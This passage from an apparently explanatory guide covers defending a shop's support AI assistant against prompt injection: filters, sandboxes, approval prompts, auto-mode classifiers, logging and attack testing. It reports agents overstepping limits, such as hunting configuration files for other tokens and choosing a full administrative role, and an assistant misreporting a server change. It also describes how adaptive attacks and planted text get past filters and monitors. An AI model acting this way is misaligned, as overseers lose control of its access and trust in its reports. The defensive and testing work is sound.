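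Tests of Progent with a closed model and an open-weight one support this. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, the closed model, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with the open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. Both models already resisted most of these fixed attacks without Progent, and its checks blocked over 90% of the attacks that had still succeeded.

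The weights matter wherever a model's answer affects what the rules allow. If an open-weight model writes Progent's rules or gives FIDES its yes-or-no answers, attackers can practise their attacks on their own copy. The shop can avoid this for its most valuable actions by writing those rules by hand and keeping models out of the decision.

Control over the software around the model matters more. With either kind of model, the shop can check tool calls before they run, as long as its own code carries them out. If it buys an agent that runs on a provider's servers with built-in tools, such as the ChatGPT Deep Research agent targeted in the ShadowLeak attack, it may have nowhere to put that check and must rely on whatever limits the provider offers.

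## Filters, sandboxes, approval prompts and logs

Policy checks stop forbidden tool calls, but an attacker can still misuse the permitted ones. The shop can add defences that make planted text less likely to influence the model, and others that limit the damage or alert staff to it. No single defence is reliable, so it matters how each one fails and whether anyone would notice.

### Marking untrusted text

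The easiest layer to add is a change to the prompt. The developer puts markers around outside text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Some developers also repeat the user's request after the outside text. David C notes that Microsoft's marking techniques, and even plain XML tags, can make injection harder.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, compared several such defences on agents that work through a command line. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence can only prove itself where attacks otherwise succeed. Each figure is an average across models:

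| Defence | Attack success on the hard subset |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, another safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Rewording the outside text | about 42% |
| Markers around the outside text | about 26% |
| Explicit instructions to resist planted commands | 14.3% |

The average across the full benchmark, with 19 models and no defence, was 19.6%, so the subset overstates the danger of an ordinary task. Most models were tested with the prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the comparison with the classifiers is approximate.

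Stricter instructions are easy to try, but their effect on legitimate work varies by model. With them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its legitimate work, while Gemma-3-12B completed 16.9 points less. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on the model the application will use.

Marking untrusted text works far less well against an attacker who adapts than against fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested one defence that marks text and another that repeats the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

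Marking gives no alarm when it fails. The first sign is usually a tool call that the user's request doesn't explain.

### Why a filter can be fooled

A filter checks incoming text before it reaches the main model and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. The simplest filters search for known phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

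Most commercial filters are small language models that developers have trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The filter scores each text, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. But the filter has only learned patterns from its examples, so some attacks will score as harmless, and a persistent attacker can search for one that also influences the main model.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing plainly hostile. Whether a sentence about company procedure is an attack depends on the user's task, and the filter may not have that information. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more of these attacks but also block more legitimate text.

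Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran the tests of twelve published defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks. For the defences against prompt injection, the main results were:

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repetition | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
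| Retraining the model | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Retraining the model | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparing two runs of the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. The attacker in the study had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's score. Someone emailing the shop would see only the reply, so these figures overstate how quickly they would succeed. They might still succeed, though, since human participants in a public contest also produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters.

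Llama Guard and Qwen Guard had weak results in *INFUSE* because their developers built them to recognise harmful conversation, and a planted request to upload a file may contain no harmful language. A buyer should check that a "guard" product was made to detect injection.

### How filters fail for honest users

Users soon complain when a filter blocks too much, but the filter keeps no record of the attacks it misses. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) measured overblocking on two sets of harmless prompts, one of ordinary prompts and one of 113 prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override".

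| Filter | Ordinary prompts blocked | Prompts with trigger words blocked | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The last column shows how much the trigger words mattered. Removing them more than halved Protect AI's false alarms but cut Lakera Guard's by only about 11 points, so something else about those prompts must have caused its false alarms.

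Models retrained to resist injection had a similar fault. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, a Llama model retrained with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%. It had learned to treat whatever came last as suspect, as had the larger models retrained with SecAlign. A customer who asks about a refund and then a delivery in the same email could get an answer only about the refund.

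### The case for keeping a filter

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted instructions researchers have found on the open web are crude and recycled, so a filter would probably stop many of them. Filters also force attackers to make more attempts, which gives staff more chances to notice them.

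The shop should pass flagged emails to an employee instead of deleting them, so that a false alarm only delays an answer. It should not give the assistant more access just because a filter is in place. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. The same caution applies to detectors that read a model's internal activity.

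### Treating the model's output as untrusted

When an attack gets past the filter, the attacker may control part of what the model writes. Other software often trusts this text because it comes from inside the application. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, a study from August, argue that the model usually creates no new flaw here. It gives outsiders a way to reach old ones:

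- **SQL injection:** the model writes a database query and the application runs it. Parameterised queries are not enough, because they protect values within a query whose structure the developer has fixed, and here the model writes the structure.
- **Cross-site scripting:** the application displays the model's answer as live web code, so a script in the answer runs in the user's browser. A documented flaw of this kind in DeepSeek's chat page exposed users' login tokens.
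- **Server-side request forgery:** the model chooses a web address and the server fetches it. The address may be an internal page that outsiders can't open themselves.

One case they cite closely resembles the support assistant. A shop's chatbot looked up any order number without checking whose order it was. Order numbers were predictable and requests were unlimited, so an outsider could collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. The fault was in the lookup, which would have been just as unsafe behind an ordinary web form.

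Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery on a ticket website they had built, where an assistant could fetch any address. The same machine hosted an administration page that accepted requests only from that machine, including the assistant's. They attacked each of seven models ten times. Five made an unauthorised change every time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

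The researchers then put a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt. This stopped every direct attack, but not all of those planted in a customer review. Planted attacks on one Llama model succeeded in all ten attempts, up from six, while those on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss fell from five successes to none. The researchers had also changed the planted text to get around the list, so the list itself may not have made Llama more vulnerable. A list in the prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas the code that fetches the page can enforce the same list regardless of what the model does.

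Their recommended defences cover four layers:

| Layer | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Server-side request forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the model to refuse destructive queries | Tell it not to write web code | List the permitted addresses |
| Model | Prefer one that refuses plainly destructive requests | Don't rely on the model | Prefer one that resists such requests in tests |
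| Application | Use a read-only database account, permit only certain tables and reject destructive queries | Convert or clean the answer before displaying it | Build the address from a checked record number and refuse internal addresses |
| Network | Has little effect | Has little effect | Block outgoing requests by default |

The paper treats the application layer as the most important because it works whatever the model does. Its experiment tested only the prompt layer, but the application and network measures are long established in web security.

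Ordinary code can also check an answer for secrets before anyone sees it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three made-up credentials in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed. A fixed filter that blocked any answer repeating text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts.

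That result is less conclusive than it seems because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text. A secret that leaked in an altered form would have passed the filter and still been scored as a success for the filter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which is safer because a model can't output a password it never received.

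### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. If planted text gets the agent to delete files or search for passwords, only what is inside the sandbox is at risk.

Sandboxes usually fail because somebody has made an opening in them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but demanding to maintain, because every new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A developer in a hurry may give the sandbox access to a whole home folder so that one script will run. Comparing the sandbox's permissions with the inventory will reveal such openings, as will running a test command that tries to read a file the sandbox should block.

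Network limits control where the agent can send data. The safest default is to block every destination and allow only those the work requires. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend explicitly blocking internal addresses and cloud metadata services, which can supply login credentials to programs on a rented server. Internal administration pages should also require a login, because an agent inside the network can pass any check based only on location.

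Attackers can still get data out through a permitted destination. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft service on the permitted list passed the stolen text to the attacker. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets developers restrict the type of web request as well as the domain, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). This can prevent the agent from submitting data to a site, but a request to read a page can still include private data in its URL.

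Blocked requests are useful evidence, since a support assistant has no reason to contact an unknown server. A leak through a permitted site is harder to see, but it may produce unusually long URLs or many requests in a short time.

### Short-lived, narrow credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as keys or tokens, to use other systems. Each credential should permit only what the current task requires and expire soon afterwards. In the Cline incident, the attacker published an unauthorised release using a credential that was still valid almost seven weeks after the first warning. A credential that lasted an hour would have given the attacker much less time.

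Narrow credentials help only if the agent can't find broader ones. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another agent that needed to set up read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control. Nobody had attacked either agent, but an attacker could use planted text to exploit the same access.

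A separate service should hold the powerful credentials and issue temporary ones that the agent can't extend. Staff should look for attempts to use expired credentials, credentials used from an unfamiliar machine, and requests for permissions the task doesn't need.

### Restricted product modes

Users of a finished product can't build these layers themselves, but some products have a setting that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads.

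OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists gaps that an administrator could easily miss. The setting doesn't affect Codex's network access, and it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps in workspaces that an organisation manages. OpenAI advises against enabling any action that writes data unless the administrator is sure an attacker can't see the result. A comment on a public page, for example, could leak private data. Users with personal accounts can also switch the mode off for a single chat, so an attacker might persuade them to.

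### What an approval prompt has to show

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person accepts or refuses an action. It can stop a harmful action that every other layer would permit, but only if the person understands what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a single raw command, and some show no details.

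A command's effects may not be obvious to the user approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, and some reports involved both.

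An approval prompt should show the real destination, the amount or data involved, and the effect of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the prompt should restate the user's request and show the combined result of several steps, since each step may look harmless alone. Approval must apply only to the exact action shown, so if the agent changes the recipient afterwards, it has to ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action.

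Ordinary code should build the approval prompt from the tool call itself, because planted text can also influence a description written by the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Lies-in-the-Loop" Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx manipulated approval prompts so that dangerous actions appeared harmless. The attack on Cursor through a poisoned tool description worked partly because Cursor's approval box hid the data that the tool would send.

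### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when asked about the whole task.

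Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Even so, the results suggest that approval prompts are a weak last line of defence once someone has already approved fifty of them.

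Users also try to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. Applications should therefore be cautious about removing a prompt just because a user has repeatedly approved it.

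Showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. Agents completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, though the approvers were simulated. The paper also limits how often an agent can ask and locks it out after repeated refusals, so an attacker can't keep asking until a tired user accepts.

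Approval fatigue shows up in the records as decisions made within a second or two, an approval rate close to 100%, and a growing number of permanent exceptions.

### Automatic approval

Another answer to fatigue is to have a model decide. Claude Code's auto mode works in these steps:

1. A detector scans each tool result for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the result.
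2. The agent proposes an action. Fixed rules allow low-risk ones, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
3. For other actions, a quick classifier answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked.
4. If the answer is yes, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks a person. If nobody is present, it stops.

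The classifier in steps 3 and 4 receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text planted in tool results therefore can't reach it directly. An attacker has to get the agent to propose an action that also looks consistent with the user's request.

Adding the slower check reduces false alarms but lets more dangers through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%, against 8.5% for the quick classifier alone. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

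In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had stopped. Adding a tired human reviewer would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests of its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

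The evidence about prompt injection is less clear. In the test by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran with no permission checks, so auto mode had little to block. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what such a layer can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

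Automatic approval is a good replacement for prompts that nobody reads. But because a model makes the decision, it can't give the guarantee that a fixed rule can. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What to log

Without logs, the shop may never learn that an attack happened, although logs don't stop one in progress. David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, its tool calls and its requests to other services. For each action, the shop should also record which policy check applied, who approved it and which documents were in the context.

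The record has to come from the systems that carry out the actions, because the model's account may be incomplete. In one of the attacks by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the assistant reported an empty response when the server had made a change, which only the server's log showed. The agent should not be able to edit or delete these logs. They will also contain customers' private messages, so the shop must restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

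Failed calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the attacker made ten attempts per round. The defences that failed did so between rounds 39 and 277, after hundreds or thousands of attempts that had achieved little or nothing. The serious leak then came in a single round, so staff who wait for signs of gradual progress would probably be too late.

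| Failed or unusual event | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A lookup of an order outside the sender's account | Planted text is trying to reach another customer's data |
| An email to an address that the rules don't allow | An attempt to send data out |
| A request to an internal or unknown address | A search for other systems, or an attempt to send data out |
| A refund above the limit, or a second one for the same order | Someone is testing the payment rules |
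| Several different calls soon after a refusal | The agent is looking for a way around the block |
| Many similar messages from one sender | Someone is refining an attack |

One failure proves little, since *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, so legitimate tasks produce some of these events too. The shop should first learn how many occur in a normal week, then set alerts for unusual numbers and combinations. Even a single attempt to email a customer's records to a stranger should trigger an immediate alert.

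### After a suspected injection

Staff should be able to stop the assistant without closing the shop. A sensible order of work is:

1. Switch off the tools that send messages, move money or change records. Customers' emails can wait for an employee.
2. Save the logs, the suspicious text, the assistant's stored memory and the current settings before anyone cleans up.
3. Cancel every credential the assistant could reach, including those it has no record of using.
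4. Find out which other sessions read the same text, and remove it from document collections and memory. Deleting only the original email leaves any notes the assistant made from it.
5. Use the logs of the email, order and payment systems to establish what happened. Reverse what can be reversed and tell the people affected, as data protection law may require.
6. Close the route with a rule or by removing access, then repeat the attack in a safe copy of the application before switching the tools back on.

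Employees shouldn't paste the suspicious text into another assistant that has tools, because any injection in it may work there too. OpenAI uses the attack techniques it sees in its training and safeguards. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by adding each incident to its tests.

### The layers around the refund tool

Suppose a customer forwards an attachment that contains hidden text demanding an £80 refund on the customer's own order. The shop's rules allow automatic refunds of up to £30 and send larger ones to an employee. The attack meets these layers:

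| Layer | What the shop does | How the attack could get past | What staff might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Code marks the email and attachment as outside text | The model follows the hidden text anyway | A refund request that the customer's message doesn't mention |
| Filter | Flagged messages go to an employee | The text resembles an ordinary complaint | No alarm, since the filter missed it |
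| Output handling | Code accepts only the sender's own order numbers and a reason from a fixed list | The model gives a false reason from the list | The reason doesn't match the customer's email or photo |
| Network limits | The assistant can reach the refund service but no other part of the payment system | It uses the permitted service | Blocked connections, if it tries another route first |
| Credential | A token works for one order and expires after a few minutes | The assistant uses it in time | Attempts to use it later or for another order |
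| Approval | An employee decides on refunds above £30 | The employee accepts without reading | Approvals within seconds |
| Logs | The payment system records every request and its result | Nobody looks at them | More refunds than usual, or many just under the limit |

The employee's screen should show the amount, item, payment method and customer's earlier refunds, all taken directly from the shop's records. Next to these, it should show the customer's own words as plain text, labelled as a claim. A summary by the assistant would be quicker to read, but the hidden text could have influenced it.

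The £30 limit keeps requests few enough for the employee to read each one. Raising it would save time but increase the possible loss from each unnoticed attack. Lowering it to zero would send every refund request to the same employee, who would soon approve them as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands. The shop can adjust the limit by comparing the false refunds it later finds with the time staff spend on approvals. It still needs the daily cap on automatic refunds, because an attacker who learns about the £30 limit can ask for £29 many times from different accounts.

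## Testing an application and reading the results

The shop has planned its limits, rules and logs, but it doesn't yet know whether they work. Someone may have mistyped a rule, or the refund service may still accept requests that bypass the policy check. The shop therefore has to attack its own assistant before customers use it, then use some arithmetic to judge how far the results apply to later attacks.

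### The test procedure

1. Write down what the attacker controls, knows and can see.
2. List the harmful outcomes, and write a program that detects each one in the records of the email, order and payment systems.
3. Build a complete copy of the application with invented customers and no connection to real accounts.
4. Run ordinary tasks without an attack and count how many the application completes.
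5. Fix the number of attempts per scenario. Then attack, first with published attacks and afterwards with ones that the tester revises after each failure.
6. Record which layer stopped each attempt.
7. Repeat the test after any change of model, tool or prompt.

Disagreements over whether a defence works often come down to different assumptions about the attacker, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. Their own assumptions are a sensible default. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the application's design and defences, and revises attacks after failures, but can't alter the model or the policy check. If the shop runs an open-weight model, the tester should also assume that the attacker has a copy to practise on. The routes into the support assistant differ in how much an attacker learns from a failure:

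| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Email from the attacker's own account | The message and its attachments | Every reply |
| Attachment that an honest customer forwards | The file | Nothing, unless data leaks |
| Delivery instructions on the order form | A short text in one order record | Replies about that order |

Each route needs its own test scenarios, because a model may resist planted text in one place and follow it in another. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted in.

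*CodeIPI*, a ready-made test for coding agents, is a good example of a safe test copy. The agent works in a container with no network connection and only fake secrets, so a leak harms nobody. Ten of the 45 cases contain no attack, so the tester can count false alarms. The shop could likewise invent a customer with an unusual address and count it as a leak if that address appears in a reply to anyone else.

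Before trusting a low success rate, the tester should check that the model can perform the harmful action. Damianakis and Psounis gave their target model each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request, up to 50 times, to find out which ones it could complete. If the shop's model can't fill in the refund form when an employee asks, a failed refund attack is not evidence that the model resists prompt injection.

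Testing only the complete application can also hide a broken layer. If the model refuses every attack, the policy check never has to block anything. The shop should therefore test the check separately by sending it forbidden calls directly, as though an attacker had already fooled the model. Testing the model without its safeguards also shows how much the application depends on them.

Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the application still completes with a defence switched on. It matters because an assistant that passes every email to staff would resist all attacks but be useless. Measuring it requires a realistic set of tasks. For the shop, these should include legitimate emails that are hard to handle, such as one that asks about two orders or quotes a suspicious message the customer has received.

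The people who repair the application should not see all the tests, so that the hidden ones can show whether the repair works on new attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested auto mode with a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

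Such comparisons are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. If the shop changes its model and its system prompt together, it can't tell which one caused a new failure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls the approach behind a study of 14 models an "isolated-variable method".

Every new model version needs a new test. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test, even after 200 attempts per scenario. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface with extended thinking. The later test may have been harder, since Anthropic had said after the first result that it would develop stronger attacks, but either way the first result did not predict the second.

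### AgentDojo and why fixed attack sets go stale

AgentDojo's design is a good template for a private test. Each case combines a user task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks an agent to summarise an article that Bob posted on Slack and send the summary to Alice, while the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

1. The benchmark places the attack text in something the agent will read, here the article's web page.
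2. The agent works through the user's task with tools that change simulated accounts.
3. A program inspects the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task.
4. Another check determines whether the attacker reached the goal.

Programs inspect the accounts, so an agent can't pass by saying that it ignored the attack. In version 1.2.2, 560 of the 949 cases involve office work, so the overall average mostly reflects that environment. An attacker in the AutoPI study succeeded in 75.2% of the office cases and 96.9% of the others. Anyone testing a banking or messaging application would need the separate figures for that environment.

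AgentDojo also includes ready-written attacks, which are the part that becomes outdated. Model developers and defence designers can see them, and newer models resist them better. The best-known attack succeeded in 30.7% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, in a somewhat different set-up, compared with 10.4% against the more recent Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that Qwen is now fairly safe.

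Adaptive attackers succeeded in up to 84.1% of the same cases against Qwen, so the low rate for the fixed attack showed mainly that Qwen could resist that attack. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 4.5 that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". These datasets are still useful as a quick check after each change, because an application that fails against an old, public attack needs repair before harder tests.

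### AutoPI and technique coverage

AutoPI (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) is an automated attacker that needs only to send text and observe what the agent does. It uses a catalogue of 34 techniques for writing an injection, such as claiming authority or presenting the request as fiction. The researchers measure both attack success and technique coverage, which is the number of techniques that appear in at least one successful attack.

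They compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers. For Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the success rates in the table give every adaptive attacker roughly the same amount of computing. Rates are shares of scenarios with at least one success:

| Attacker | Success against Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that worked on Qwen | Success against Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 of 34 | 4.1% |
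| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, aiming for coverage | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, aiming for success | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 6.2% |

The third rival, AutoDojo, doesn't support the office cases. It succeeded in 62.2% of the others against Qwen, also with 21 techniques.

The two models looked fairly similar under the fixed attack but very different under adaptive ones. AutoPI succeeded against Haiku, a closed model, in only six of 97 scenarios, even with up to 529 attempts at each. The paper's abstract reports AutoPI's success rate on Haiku as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios. A Qwen model wrote all of AutoPI's attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better against Haiku.

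Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios on Qwen as the coverage version of AutoPI, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A team that tested with this attacker, then trained or filtered against the attacks it found, might remain vulnerable to techniques the attacker rarely used. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from Google for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general search missed the model's worst weakness. The model resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

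AutoPI's lead in coverage comes partly from how the researchers measured it. They wrote the catalogue that AutoPI is designed to search. When they compared equal numbers of successful attacks, the lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner. Coverage is still worth asking a testing company about, because a report of 500 failed attacks is much less reassuring if all 500 were variations on one idea.

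The researchers also collected attacks that had worked on Qwen and replayed each one unchanged after adding a defence around the model. The comparison covers 351 scenarios:

| Defence | Attacks that worked again |
|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% |
| Progent | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |

All three defences enforce rules around the agent, and they stopped more than 90% of attacks that were known to work without them. They also cut benign utility by 18 to 32 percentage points, which many businesses would find unacceptable. The attack success rates are lower bounds, because AutoPI did not revise its attacks for the defences. Rules written for one application might reduce utility less than general ones, but the shop would have to measure this.

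AutoPI had access to the user's task and a full record of each failure, so its results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They are more useful for identifying which weaknesses exist. The code is public, and a tester can connect it to a new application with a small adapter.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Attack success against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred on a Gray Swan benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly states. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to an adaptive coding test, but Anthropic's system card gives results after one, ten and a hundred attempts only for Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, which draws on attacks from a public contest. The benchmark has one version for indirect injection and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks,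 so anyone quoting a figure from it should check which version it describes.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for a hundred. The next table compares such calculations with the measured rates, including those from the card's separate adaptive tests:

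| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | about 75% | 17.5% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | about 45% | 10.0% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, no safeguards | 0.71% | 200 | about 76% | 28.6% |

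A mixture of easier and harder scenarios can account for the gap. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the tool-use scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would also fit, and a new kind of attack might succeed in some of the 37%.

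On this reading, the average of 4.7% describes neither group. An attacker facing a vulnerable scenario would succeed more than half the time within ten attempts and almost always within a hundred. The shop needs to know which of its tasks are vulnerable, so it should keep the result for each scenario as well as the average.

The formula therefore does not reliably predict the result of many attempts from the result of one. It usually overestimates the attacker's success when scenarios vary, though an attacker who learns from failures could do better than it predicts. The tester should run a realistic number of attempts on each scenario and report the share of scenarios broken within that number. For the support assistant, a hundred is more realistic than one, because attackers can practise on the same model through their own accounts.

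Results can also mislead when a test has few scenarios. In Anthropic's computer-use test, every published rate for 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. A single scenario would then change the rate by about seven points. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a lower rate for Opus 5, 2.0% after 15 attempts, but it isn't directly comparable with these figures because the test may contain different attacks. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on prompt injection in agents. A team planning to use either model should start with that section and note the number of attempts beside every percentage.

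### What no successes in 720 runs can establish

A run of failed attacks, like the 720 in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode (72 scenarios, ten runs each), limits how high the true success rate is likely to be. If each of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

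- If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound is 3/720, or 0.42%.
- If only the 72 scenarios are independent, it is 3/72, or 4.2%.

The second bound is safer because ten runs of the same attack on the same model are likely to give similar results, so they add much less information than ten new scenarios would.

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. The user asked for a summary of a website, and the attacker's code ended up running on the user's machine. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

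Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is well above the commissioned test's 4.2%, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

The results are compatible because the rule of three applies only to scenarios drawn from the same source as the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used unchanged on the newer models. Rehberger built an attack specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode. Such an attack could be extremely rare among all possible attacks and still be the one an attacker chooses. Running the original 72 scenarios more times would not have revealed it.

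The commissioned test also left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect the models to a browser. The test used versions from July, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated the competing product. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and Rehberger's main advice is to keep the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it.

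### Many hostile messages

A support assistant faces many attackers over its lifetime, so even a low rate per message can produce a success. The table gives the chance of at least one success if every hostile message has the same independent chance:

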